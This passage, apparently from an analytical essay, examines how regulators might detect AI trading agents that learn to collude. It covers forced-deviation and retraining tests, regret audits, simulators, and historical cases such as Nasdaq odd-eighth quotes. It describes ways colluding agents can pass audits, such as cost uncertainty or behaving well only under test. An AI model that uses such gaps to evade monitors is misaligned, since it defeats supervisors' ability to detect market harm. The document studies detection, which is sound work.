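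In October 2025, Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. He said the Bank would keep monitoring the technology and would normally take any concern first to the firms involved and then to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This warning about what could happen is compatible with his earlier assessment of the market as it was.

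US Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook said in November 2025 theoretical studies had found that some trading algorithms can learn to collude without explicit coordination or intent, according to American Banker's *Cook sees risk in gen AI manipulated financial trading*. In a speech in Milan a year later, Governor Michael Barr called for protection against collusion, manipulation and trading strategies that cause serious volatility. TNOnline's *Fed*, a Brazilian report on the speech, adds that he thought algorithms could come to collude without explicit instructions.

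According to CNA, 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's November 2026 stability report named AI as a salient risk. They pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing and a possible fall in AI companies' earnings, so the figure is little evidence of concern over trading agents. Rathi, the chief of the UK's FCA, said in October that AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse (Investment Week, *FCA chief*, 2026).

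Breeden came closest to addressing the problem of supervision in June 2026, when she said that regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a person to approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. In her view, the question for financial stability is now both whether firms can use their models well and whether the system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour.

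The Bank's November report says recent incidents have further shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". It links these developments mainly to cyber and operational risks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee also considered what could happen to markets when agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions.

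The Bank denies that it is waiting for problems to occur. In April 2026, it told the Treasury Committee that it was already running scenario analyses and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). One of these is Project Logos, the joint study of herding. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will compare asset managers built on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June 2026.

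Project Logos should help central banks recognise agents that react alike. It is less clearly aimed at agents that change one another's strategies, and it observes its subjects more completely than any supervisor can in a real market. The Bank also has experience with multi-round stress simulations, in which financial firms respond as they learn of each other's actions. If firms entered copies of their agents in such an exercise, the Bank could observe both sides of an interaction without the firms seeing each other's programs.

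### How far "cannot observe" is true

Supervisors may have the relevant records and still not recognise a learning loop. Dou and colleagues, Koulouris and Campajola, and Tran and Yu did not ask compliance officers or exchange analysts to pick out coordinating agents from trading records. The researchers knew which agents were in the market and could rerun it as often as they liked, so their success is little evidence of how a supervisor would do with one history and no knowledge of who was learning. A fair test would give supervisors the records they normally have, drawn from simulated markets with and without learning loops, and count missed loops and false alarms.

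A firm can observe its own agent's learning, though not its rival's. It can find out that its agent has learned to hold back and under what conditions the agent would compete harder, but it may not be able to tell whether a rival's learning caused the restraint.

An exchange can see coordinated behaviour on its own order book, including how quickly each firm responds to the others. It can't see whether learning produced that behaviour, and if firms coordinate across several exchanges, each exchange may see only part of the pattern.

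The claim is weakest for the regulator. Outside researchers found coordination among Nasdaq dealers in the 1990s from public quotes, and a regulator has access to far more data. Once it suspects particular firms, it can obtain nearly all the existing information about both sides of a loop within its jurisdiction. But it has no routine way to identify which firms to suspect, and no guarantee that they will have saved earlier versions of their agents.

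## Tests that need access to the agents

Trading records can't show how an agent would respond to a departure that never happened. An investigator who has the agents, or working copies of them, can cause the departure in a simulated market, then rerun the same period without it.

### Forced deviation

A forced-deviation test needs copies of all the agents, including whatever they remember of recent prices, and a simulator to run them in. The investigator switches off learning, so that any response comes from strategies the agents already have, and runs the market three times with the same random events:

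1. Nobody interferes.
2. The investigator forces one agent to make a different trade and makes the others repeat their trades from run 1.
3. The investigator forces the same trade but lets the others respond.

After the forced trade, the agent follows its own strategy again. Take the two share traders who each buy 300 shares a round, and who both go back to the competitive order of 400 for two rounds after an unusually large price rise. If the investigator forces one of them to buy 450, its profits are:

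| Run | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No interference | $18.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 | $54.00 |
| 2. Other trader held at 300 | $20.25 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $60.25 |
| 3. Other trader free to respond | $20.25 | $16.00 | $16.00 | $52.25 |

The departure gains $6.25 if the other trader ignores it, but the other trader's response costs $8.00, leaving a net loss of $1.75. The test result is positive because the departure is profitable only if the other trader doesn't respond.

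The test raises a false alarm if the response was purely self-interested, so the investigator should count only the part of the response beyond what self-interest would produce, as Tran and Yu did.

The test can also miss coordination. Switching off learning hides any response that comes from new learning, as with Banchio and Mantegazza's coupled agents, so the test is worth repeating with learning on. An agent that rounds prices may not detect a small departure, and in a noisy market the investigator needs many paired runs to measure the average response. Even a clear positive result does not show whether the agents would compete if the response disappeared.

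### Retraining one agent against the others

An investigator who has to choose which departure to force could miss the profitable ones. Best-response retraining is a way to search for them. The investigator replaces one agent with a new learner, stops the other agents from learning, and trains the new one. If the new learner then earns more in fresh rounds than the agent it replaced, it has found a profitable departure.

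There are two ways to hold the others fixed. In the liquidation game, Koulouris and Campajola made the rival repeat a set schedule of sales whatever happened. An investigator can instead keep the rival's strategy but let it respond to prices. Running both versions helps to separate the possible causes of high profits:

| Newcomer gains against a set schedule | Newcomer gains against rivals that respond | Likely explanation |
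|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The rivals' responses make restraint pay |
| Yes | Yes | The original agent had learned a poor strategy, perhaps through bad luck |
| No | No | The original agent was already competing as hard as was profitable |

In the last case, profits may still be high because there are few competitors. The investigator can confirm a profitable departure by running it again. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the newcomer may have trained too briefly or settled on a poor strategy.

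### A worked case from electricity

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) applies both ideas to four simulated power producers in a network of seven locations. In each round, every producer's agent states the prices at which it will supply power. The market operator then meets demand at the lowest stated cost that the transmission lines allow. Each agent sees its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not its rivals' bids.

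The researchers trained agents in 18 versions of this market, with and without limits on the lines, at three levels of demand and with three degrees of difference between the producers' costs. Prices rose furthest above the competitive level when the lines had limits. But the researchers defined the competitive level as the price when every producer bids its true cost, which is a stricter benchmark than a Nash equilibrium. Producers protected from competition by crowded lines would charge more than cost even if each acted alone, so the high prices were not proof of collusion.

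Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked three suspicious versions for further tests. They looked for stable behaviour, bids that were not stuck at the permitted limit, and some unused opportunity to profit by departing. They then applied three criteria:

- Punishment. One producer switches to whatever bid earns it most at once, given its rivals' latest bids. The result is positive if the rivals temporarily lower their bids, reduce its profit and then return to their old bids.
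- Short-sightedness. The researchers retrain the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. They expected colluding agents to compete harder after this change.
- Best responses in turn. Starting from the learned bids, each producer in turn switches to its most profitable immediate bid, over and over. The result is positive if the first to switch gain initially but end up with less than they had before.

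They could calculate the most profitable bid directly, without training a newcomer, because they knew the operator's rule.

| Market version | Punishment | Bids of short-sighted agents | Best responses in turn | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | By all three rivals | No general fall | Early gains, then mostly lower profits | Consistent with collusion |
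| Low demand, medium cost differences | By two of three rivals | No general fall | Early gains, then lower profits for all | Consistent with collusion |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | None clear | Almost unchanged | No such pattern | Market power from the network |

The short-sightedness test took away the agents' memory and foresight, which was expected to make bids more competitive but did not do so reliably. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou still count it as evidence of collusion in the two low-demand versions, because the short-sighted agents no longer punished a forced departure. But agents with almost no memory can hardly respond to earlier events, so this result was close to guaranteed. The persistence of high bids suggests that the line limits supported much of the price, as the researchers accept. In Dou and colleagues' quiet market, by contrast, removing memory eliminated the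 extra profit. The electricity agents learned to punish, but the evidence that punishment raised their prices is weak.

The training method is another reason for caution. The agents bid separately, but the networks that scored their choices during training could use joint market information. Rival companies would not normally share this information, so agents trained separately might learn to bid differently.

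These tests would be harder to run on a securities market. In the simulation, demand, costs and line limits never changed within a version, so every price movement came from the bids. Customers bought the same amount at any price, and the researchers knew each producer's cost. Securities traders both buy and sell, carry positions from one period to the next, and face customers who can wait. A market maker's cost depends partly on what its customers know. An investigator would therefore struggle to calculate a market maker's best departure or to separate a rival's response from an ordinary price move.

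### Regret and calibrated regret

Regret is the extra profit an agent could have made with different choices, given what its rivals actually did. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose using it to test for collusion. Their test treats a seller as competing if it does nearly the best it can against current market conditions, whatever the other sellers do, while a colluding seller has regret because it passes up the profit from undercutting. Each share trader that buys 300 shares, for instance, has a regret of $2.25 a round because it could have made that much more by ordering 450.

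External regret compares the agent's profit with that of the best single action repeated in every round. Calibrated regret is stricter because it considers a separate replacement for each action the agent used:

calibrated regret = the largest value, over all rules σ, of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price the agent charged in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round. The rule σ assigns a replacement to each price, such as "charge 2 whenever you charged 3".

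Suppose a market maker can charge a margin of 1, 2 or 3 cents a share. In each of rounds 1 and 2, it would sell 400 shares at 1 cent, 300 at 2 cents or 150 at 3 cents. In round 3, customers will pay a margin of only 1 cent, so it would sell 400 shares at 1 cent and none at 2 or 3 cents.

| Round | Profit at 1 cent | Profit at 2 cents | Profit at 3 cents | Margin charged | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
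| 1 | $4.00 | $6.00 | $4.50 | 3 cents | $4.50 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $6.00 | $4.50 | 3 cents | $4.50 |
| 3 | $4.00 | $0 | $0 | 1 cent | $4.00 |
| Total | $12.00 | $12.00 | $9.00 | | $13.00 |

The best single margin would have earned $12 over the three rounds, $1 less than the agent made, so the agent's external regret is −$0.33 a round. But if the agent had charged 2 cents whenever it charged 3, it would have earned $1.50 more in each of the first two rounds. Its calibrated regret is therefore $3 divided by three rounds, or $1 a round.

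### Why low external regret is not enough

The market maker in the table has no external regret because it knows when customers will pay more, and this advantage hides the profit it gives up by not undercutting. Hartline and colleagues give a similar example with two sellers. One always charges 0.66. The other charges 0.30 to customers it recognises as having low budgets and 0.66 to everybody else. No single price would have earned the second seller more, but it would have gained by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

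Private information isn't necessary for this. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that two sellers with no external regret can sustain prices as high as they like in a market where customers always buy from one of them. Suppose the competitive price is 2 and producing the good costs nothing. The sellers always charge the same price, 10 in 99% of rounds and 1,000 in the rest, and each earns about 9.90 per customer on average. A seller that always charged slightly less than 1,000 would win the expensive rounds but lose all the others, for an average of 9.82. If it always charged about 8, it would earn only about 7. But it would earn more by charging 8 instead of 10 and still charging 1,000 in the expensive rounds, so its calibrated regret is positive.

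The proof shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that ordinary algorithms find it. When Nisan and Zerah simulated two standard algorithms that minimise external regret, both converged to the competitive price. But one seller can exploit another's algorithm. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market where a rival uses a common kind of no-regret algorithm and one seller leads it into high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in competition, and their external regret shrinks towards zero. At those prices, the two sellers could not both have calibrated regret that shrinks towards zero, which is why the audit uses this stricter measure.

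### Auditing the log

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that needs one firm's log but no access to its code or its rivals. For every round, the log must contain the probability the algorithm gave each price, the price it charged and the quantity it sold.

The log doesn't include what the agent would have sold at other prices, so the auditor estimates this from the rounds in which the agent happened to charge those prices. Suppose the agent charges 2 cents at random in one round out of 20 and sells 300 shares when it does. The auditor divides 300 by the probability, 0.05, counts the resulting 6,000 shares for that round and none for the other 19, and gets the correct average of 300. The auditor also needs the agent's cost. If the auditor has only a plausible range, it calculates regret across the range and keeps the lowest figure. The agent passes if this figure, plus a margin for estimation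 error, is no more than twice a target level r.

To guarantee a reliable verdict, the number of rounds has to be at least

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest of them, π is the smallest probability the agent gives to any price, and α is the accepted chance of error. With five prices up to 1, a target of 0.1, and both π and α at 5%, this comes to about 15 million rounds. A market maker that changed its quote every second would need more than two and a half years of US stock-market hours. It would also have to choose its quote at random a quarter of the time, which few firms would accept. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so a smaller sample may be enough in practice.

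The refined audit by Hartline, Wang and Zhang no longer requires the agent to try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the log, given that sales never rise when the price does. If the market maker sells 400 shares at 1 cent and never tries 2 cents, the auditor assumes that it would also have sold 400 at 2 cents and earned $8, when it would really have earned $6. Under this "pessimistic" regret, the firm has to show that it competes, and a competitive agent can fail the audit if it tries too few prices. If the firm did not log probabilities, the auditor can estimate them from how often the agent charged each price in a short period, as long as the agent's strategy changes slowly.

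### What a regret audit can miss

Colluding agents can pass an audit when the auditor is unsure of their costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3. If the audit allowed regret of up to 0.006, the seller would pass unless the auditor could rule out the higher cost.

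This problem is worse for market makers because their costs depend on the share of their customers who are informed, which an auditor can rarely measure precisely. The audit also assumes a constant cost, but a market maker's cost can change within minutes.

Failing the audit does not prove collusion either. An agent that has learned, through bad luck, to trade too little also has regret, because a larger order would earn it more. Hartline and colleagues accept that such an agent fails, because firms can choose from several algorithms that keep regret low. But a regulator accusing a firm of punishing its rivals would still need a forced deviation.

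Agents can also charge high prices without any regret. Han's two market makers that could quote only 0.1 or 0.8 would pass the test while quoting 0.8, because neither could gain by undercutting the other. The result also depends on how the auditor defines a round. An agent with 100 units to sell by the end of the day nearly always brings in more money in the next minute by selling everything at once. The auditor would therefore have to treat the whole day as one round, which leaves far fewer rounds to analyse.

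### Learning rules that avoid dominated actions

A regulator could check whether a firm's learning rule is capable of collusion instead of auditing results. Nisan and Zerah study domination-avoiding agents, which learn to avoid any action that has almost always done worse than some particular alternative. Formally, an action is δ-dominated if a single alternative did strictly better in at least a fraction 1 − δ of past rounds. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for a small enough δ, it almost never uses δ-dominated actions in the long run.

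The two share traders show why this leads to competition. Whatever the other buys, an order above 600 shares earns less than one of 600, so both traders stop placing such orders. Once neither buys more than 600, an order below 300 always earns less than one of 300, so they stop placing those too. They then drop orders above 450, and after that orders below 375, including the cartel order of 300. If the available order sizes are close enough together, only orders near the competitive 400 remain.

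Nisan and Zerah prove that this elimination happens in any game with finitely many actions if every player is domination-avoiding. They apply the result to two identical sellers in the pricing market that Calvano et al. and Fish et al. used. If neighbouring prices on the permitted list are at most ε apart, both sellers price within 2ε of the competitive price in almost all rounds.

Many standard algorithms qualify, including all those that minimise calibrated regret. An agent with memory can also qualify, for example if it uses a domination-avoiding rule that learns separately for each remembered situation. Agents that give weight to future profit do not qualify. A Q-learning agent of this kind can keep choosing an action that always earns less immediately, because it estimates that the action will lead to higher profit later.

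The guarantee applies only in the long run and requires every agent to qualify, so one that plans ahead could exploit the rest. It is also weaker in other markets. With a third share trader, the elimination stops after the first step. Each trader then faces two others who could together buy anything from 0 to 1,200 shares, and every order up to 600 is the best reply to some total in that range, so the proof no longer rules out a cartel.

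Noise also weakens it. In the example with an asset worth 2 and a σ of 100, the restrained order of 145.8 units earns less on average than the competitive order but does better in about a third of rounds. It is therefore not dominated, and an agent that avoids dominated orders could keep using it.

### Joint testing in a simulator

A regulator with copies of several firms' agents could let them trade together in a simulated market. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) introduced a simulator in which tens of thousands of agents can send orders to an exchange. Its message formats are modelled on Nasdaq's, and the researcher sets a delay for each agent. Researchers can also load past order-book data to reproduce a particular period (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation*, 2020).

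Newer versions let many agents learn at once. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) is built for agents that execute large orders in a market where the supply of offers depends on what participants do. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Frey and colleagues, 2025) uses graphics processors to train high-frequency trading agents on a large scale.

A useful joint test would compare three conditions. The regulator first runs each firm's agent against fixed-rule traders, then runs all the firms' agents together with learning switched off, and finally lets them learn together. If the average spread is 2 cents in the first two conditions and grows to 3 cents in the last, the increase must come from the agents learning together. If the spread is already 3 cents with learning switched off, the agents' existing strategies are enough to explain it.

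In *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) show how to run such comparisons carefully. They trained 20 separate groups of ten market makers in ABIDES and tested a rule that makes the venue send more customers to the tightest quotes. For each variant of the rule, they started from the same saved agents, let the agents adapt again and compared the results on the same simulated market paths. A test with frozen agents would have measured only the rule's immediate effect.

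Applying the rule when risk seemed low, rather than at random times, reduced the cost of low-risk trades in all 20 groups, by an average of 0.04 of the minimum price step. High-risk trades became more expensive. The venue would benefit overall only if it gave low-risk costs more than 1.38 times the weight of high-risk costs. A test that measured only one group of customers would therefore have been misleading.

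The same study shows how a simulator's design can affect the result. In its main setting, the venue normally divides customers equally among the market makers, so a tighter quote wins no extra business unless the venue applies the rule. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens ordinary competition and also test versions where some customers always follow the best quote. A regulator who overlooked such an assumption could blame the agents for wide spreads that the simulator's design had made profitable.

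The amount of noise matters just as much. Dou and colleagues' agents punished departures in a quiet market but not in a noisy one, so a regulator would have to repeat the test over a range of realistic noise levels and with several training runs. A positive result would show what these agents could do together, but the regulator would still need evidence from the real market that they had done it.

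### Inspecting the network

An investigator can read a small Q-table by looking up which action has the highest value after each price. Neural networks are harder to read because their weights have no obvious economic meaning. Hartline and colleagues note that the source code of such systems gives little information about how they behave. For agents built on language models, an investigator can also read the written reasoning discussed earlier, though it is not always reliable.

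*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) makes each agent's inputs and actions readable rather than examining its network's weights. Each seller's network receives only its own price level, its rival's price level, the direction of the rival's recent price changes and how long they have lasted. This gives 375 possible situations, and in each the agent chooses among six moves, such as matching the rival or making a large cut.

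Across 100 training runs, prices averaged 1.65, about 12% above the competitive price of 1.47. Banerjee then held the rival's price two or three steps above or below its usual level for five periods. The agents raised their prices after an increase and lowered them after a cut. He interprets this as accommodating increases and punishing cuts.

The cuts are smaller than that description suggests. The agents matched 36% of a two-step cut and 31% of a three-step cut. Both figures fall within the range Tran and Yu calculated for a seller who cares only about current profit, so the cuts could reflect ordinary self-interest.

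Banerjee's forced-deviation test is stronger evidence, because a three-step price cut lost money once the rival responded. He also changed the market so that a seller who made such a cut won a group of customers who had committed to buy in advance. The cut then became profitable, and agents trained in that market charged only about 6% more than the competitive price. Protecting sellers from retaliation made them compete harder, although the scheme also rewarded them immediately for cutting prices.

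An investigator can check every situation an agent can face if the agent has only a few readable inputs. This would not work for a typical trading system. Nasdaq's order timer uses 142 categories of data, and even if each could only be high or low, there would be more than 10⁴² combinations. A firm could redesign its agent around a few readable inputs, but the new agent might learn a different strategy from the one the investigator wanted to understand.

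### Getting hold of the agents

The regret audit is the only one of these tests that works with a single firm's records. Checking whether a learning rule is domination-avoiding requires the code, and the guarantee holds only if every other agent in the market passes the same check. Forced deviation, retraining and joint simulation all require the rivals' agents. Firms would have to give these agents, like the logs discussed earlier, to a regulator or another body bound to secrecy.

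The copies must also match the agents that firms use. A copy needs the agent's strategy and current memory, plus its learning rule and settings if the investigator wants to see how it adapts. If a firm retrains its agent weekly, the copy may be out of date before the test is finished. A firm could also submit an agent that behaves well only under test. Hartline and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars reduced emissions during official tests. An investigator can feed a copy recorded market data and check that it produces the orders the firm sent, but this confirms its behaviour only in conditions that have already occurred.

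An investigator who can't obtain an agent will find it difficult to build a substitute. A program trained to imitate the agent's past orders could reproduce its usual trading quite well. But if the agents have settled into a coordinated pattern, departures from it are rare, so the records contain very few examples of how the agent responds to one.

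## Tests that need only market data

Outside researchers have found signs of coordination in price records without seeing anyone's programs or private messages. Two well-known cases concern human share dealers in the 1990s and German petrol stations after 2017, some of which were probably using software to set their prices.

### Missing fractions on Nasdaq

In the early 1990s, US share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Several dealers competed for customers in each Nasdaq share, each posting its own buying and selling prices. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined which fractions the dealers used in 100 actively traded shares. In 70 of them, including Apple, odd eighths such as $20⅛ or $20⅜ hardly ever appeared.

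If every dealer quotes in even eighths, the spread cannot be narrower than 25 cents. At that spread, a customer who buys 1,000 shares and sells them at unchanged quotes pays $250, compared with $125 at a spread of 12.5 cents. Christie and Schultz looked for innocent explanations, such as traders preferring round prices because they shorten negotiations. Neither this nor the level of trading activity explained the missing odd eighths, and comparable shares on the New York Stock Exchange had more odd-eighth quotes.

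Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. In *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) report that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and average spreads fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed on the next trading day. The cost of dealing in these shares can hardly have halved overnight, so the sudden fall in spreads is better evidence of weak competition than the earlier lack of odd-eighth quotes. In *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, Christie and Schultz (1999) found 67 shares whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. Many of these changes took no more than a day, and spreads changed dramatically with them.

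Some economists disputed that this was collusion. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd eighth quotes*, pointed to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who agrees to match the best price. A dealer who narrows their quote then wins little extra business. This can explain why spreads were wide, but less easily why they halved in a day. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, showed in a model that competition between dealers need not push spreads down to cost when prices move in fixed steps, and that dealers can coordinate by avoiding odd fractions. Both market structure and coordination could therefore have contributed.

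Investigators needed more than quotes to find out how the convention lasted. In August 1996 the SEC reported that dealers who broke it were sometimes harassed or refused trades. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), the official notice of its case against 24 firms, says the convention applied whenever a dealer's own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart. The department found no sign of an express agreement among all the dealers. Its proposed settlement required each firm to record its traders' telephone calls for at least 3.5% of their working hours, up to 70 hours a week, and have compliance staff listen to the tapes. Under the settlement, parallel conduct alone would not be enough to find a violation.

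Taped phone calls would not help with trading agents, which don't telephone one another. Another remedy did not require proof of what anyone had said. From January 1997, new rules added prices from electronic trading networks to Nasdaq's displayed best quotes, as Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) describe, which exposed the dealers to more competition. According to Han, the firms also paid about $900 million to settle an investor lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing.

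The SEC also found that the National Association of Securities Dealers, which oversaw Nasdaq, knew of evidence of the convention by 1990. The association failed to investigate properly, and the SEC blamed its weak enforcement partly on the dealers' influence. Two academics used quote data to make the pattern public in 1994.

### Petrol stations that changed their habits

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database in real time. Software marketed as using AI to set prices became widely available to them in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) therefore inferred adoption from how each station's prices behaved.

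Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the method and results. For each station, the researchers looked for the week of the largest change, or break, in each of four measures of its pricing: how many times a day it changed prices, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it reacted to crude-oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

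Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious manager might both buy the software and raise profits in other ways. The researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that its headquarters was supporting the software. They then estimated the effect of adoption using only the part of adoption that this share predicted. This removes the manager's influence if headquarters didn't base its decision on the circumstances of individual stations. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

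In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted the software than where none had, and they did not rise where only some had. Margins also did not rise at adopting stations without local rivals. If the software had raised profits just by forecasting demand better, those stations should have gained too, so weaker competition is a more likely explanation. Where all the stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

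Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported in an earlier draft that margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. One would expect such a delay if the programs had to learn to coordinate, although managers could also have needed a year to adjust the settings.

The main weakness is that nobody checked the list of adopters against sales records. The 2021 draft identified adopters by three habits, which only partly overlap with the four used later, and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. The classification evidently depends on what researchers choose to measure. Speed of reaction to competitors is one of the four habits, so adopters should be expected to respond quickly. The difference between their responses to cuts and to increases is more informative.

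Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, provides a useful check because he knew which algorithm each Swedish station used between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful used AI, and their average margins were somewhat lower than before, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Fixed-rule algorithms were common, and where a station had only one competitor within a ten-minute drive, algorithms seemed to respond to price cuts faster than people did. There were too few AI stations to overturn the German result on margins, but the fast responses show that quick matching doesn't prove an algorithm is learning.

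### What made these patterns visible

In both cases, the records showed each seller's price under its name. Researchers also had comparison groups, such as New York-listed shares or towns where no station had adopted the software. And behaviour changed around outside events that gave researchers a reason to look for a change, namely the newspaper reports in 1994 and the arrival of the software in 2017.

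An exchange can identify the traders in its own market, but an outsider with data from an anonymous order book cannot. Dating changes in strategy is harder for both, because an agent that learns after every trade may change its strategy gradually over months. If a firm retrains its agent weekly, a regulator has 52 possible dates a year to examine, and any real effect could be spread over many of them.

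Coordination may also leave a less obvious sign. US shares now trade in cents, and two agents that always keep a 3-cent spread will post quotes that end in every digit as the share price moves. A supervisor would have to judge whether 3 cents is too wide, which is difficult because a wide spread can have innocent causes. Another approach is to measure statistically how orders and quotes influence one another.

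### Events that trigger more events

A large trade often sets off others. One way to measure this is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971 and which researchers also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. It treats every event, such as a trade or a price change, as temporarily raising the chance of further events:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of events at time t, and μ is the background rate of events caused by news and other outside factors. The sum covers all past events, and tᵢ is the time of event i. The function φ gives how much an event still raises the rate after a given delay, and it falls towards zero as the delay grows.

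The total area under φ is the branching ratio, n, which is the average number of events that each event triggers directly. If n is 0.8, one outside event triggers 0.8 others on average, those trigger 0.64 more, and so on:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

The outside event therefore leads to five events in total, including itself, and earlier events cause four in every five events in the market. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1, the average total has no limit, so a small piece of news could set off an enormous amount of trading.

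Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated n, the share of events that the market generates by itself, for S&P 500 futures. They found that it rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards, which suggested that automated trading had made the market more self-driven. But Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, allowed the influence of an event to fade much more slowly and found that n had been close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They argued that automation had made events follow one another faster but had not increased n.

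Filimonov and Sornette replied in 2015 that estimates near 1 could come from outliers and from changes in the background rate. A simple formula, which Hardiman and Bouchaud proposed in 2014, makes the second problem easy to see. It uses only the number of events in long periods of equal length:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

Suppose that events never trigger one another, but half of all periods are quiet, averaging 50 events, and half are busy, averaging 150. The mean is 100. The variance is 2,600, of which 100 comes from chance and 2,500 from the difference between quiet and busy periods. The formula gives an n of 0.80, although the true value is zero.

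Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) let the background rate vary over time and rejected the hypothesis that n equals 1 in the markets they studied. Their case is stronger than the case for n equal to 1, because real trading has busy openings, scheduled news and quiet lunch hours. But a background rate that can vary freely may also absorb slow feedback between traders, so their estimates of n could be too low. A supervisor should probably put little weight on the level of n and check whether it changes under comparable conditions.

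Even an accurate estimate of n does not show whether different traders are reacting to each other. An execution program that splits one client's order into 100 pieces produces a burst of trades that looks self-exciting, although they all come from one decision. n is also unsuitable for detecting agents that have learned to compete less. Two market makers that hold their spreads at 3 cents may generate fewer events than two that keep undercutting each other, so n could fall as customers' costs rise.

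### Who follows whom

An analyst can test whether one trader responds to another by measuring lead and lag, which means shifting one trader's record in time against the other's to find the delay at which they match best. If B's spread most closely matches A's spread from two seconds earlier, A leads B.

Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), is a more general version of this idea. It measures how much A's past helps to predict B's next move once the analyst already knows B's past:

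T(A→B) = H(B's next move, given B's past) − H(B's next move, given both pasts)

Uncertainty, written H, is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. Suppose A tosses a coin each minute to choose between a 2-cent and a 3-cent spread, and B copies A's previous choice 90% of the time. Without A's record, the uncertainty about B's next spread is 1 bit. With A's record, it falls to 0.47 bits, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.53 bits. The transfer entropy from B to A is zero. Transfer entropy can also detect relationships that a simple correlation misses, such as B widening its spread whenever A makes a large change in either direction.

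Transfer entropy can be high even when one trader has no influence on the other. Suppose both traders copy the state of the futures market, A after one minute and B after two. A's spread then predicts B's perfectly, and the transfer entropy from A to B is a full bit, yet B would behave the same if A did not exist. Including the futures market in the known past reduces the transfer entropy to zero. This works only if the analyst has thought of the common cause and can measure it, which may not be true of a shared news service or a forecast that both traders buy.

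The test also needs much more data as the histories get longer. If each trader has three possible spreads and the analyst uses the last five from both, there are 59,049 possible histories. Most will occur rarely or never, and chance patterns in the few examples of each will make the estimate too high. Analysts can check for this by repeatedly shuffling A's record, which breaks any real link to B, and seeing how often the shuffled data give an equally high estimate.

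### Why these measures don't identify learning

B may have learned to copy A 90% of the time through months of trial and error, or a programmer may have written that rule in one line. Transfer entropy cannot distinguish these cases, because the trades and the delay are the same in both. The branching ratio has the same limitation, since fixed rules can also make one sale trigger the next, as they did in the flash crash.

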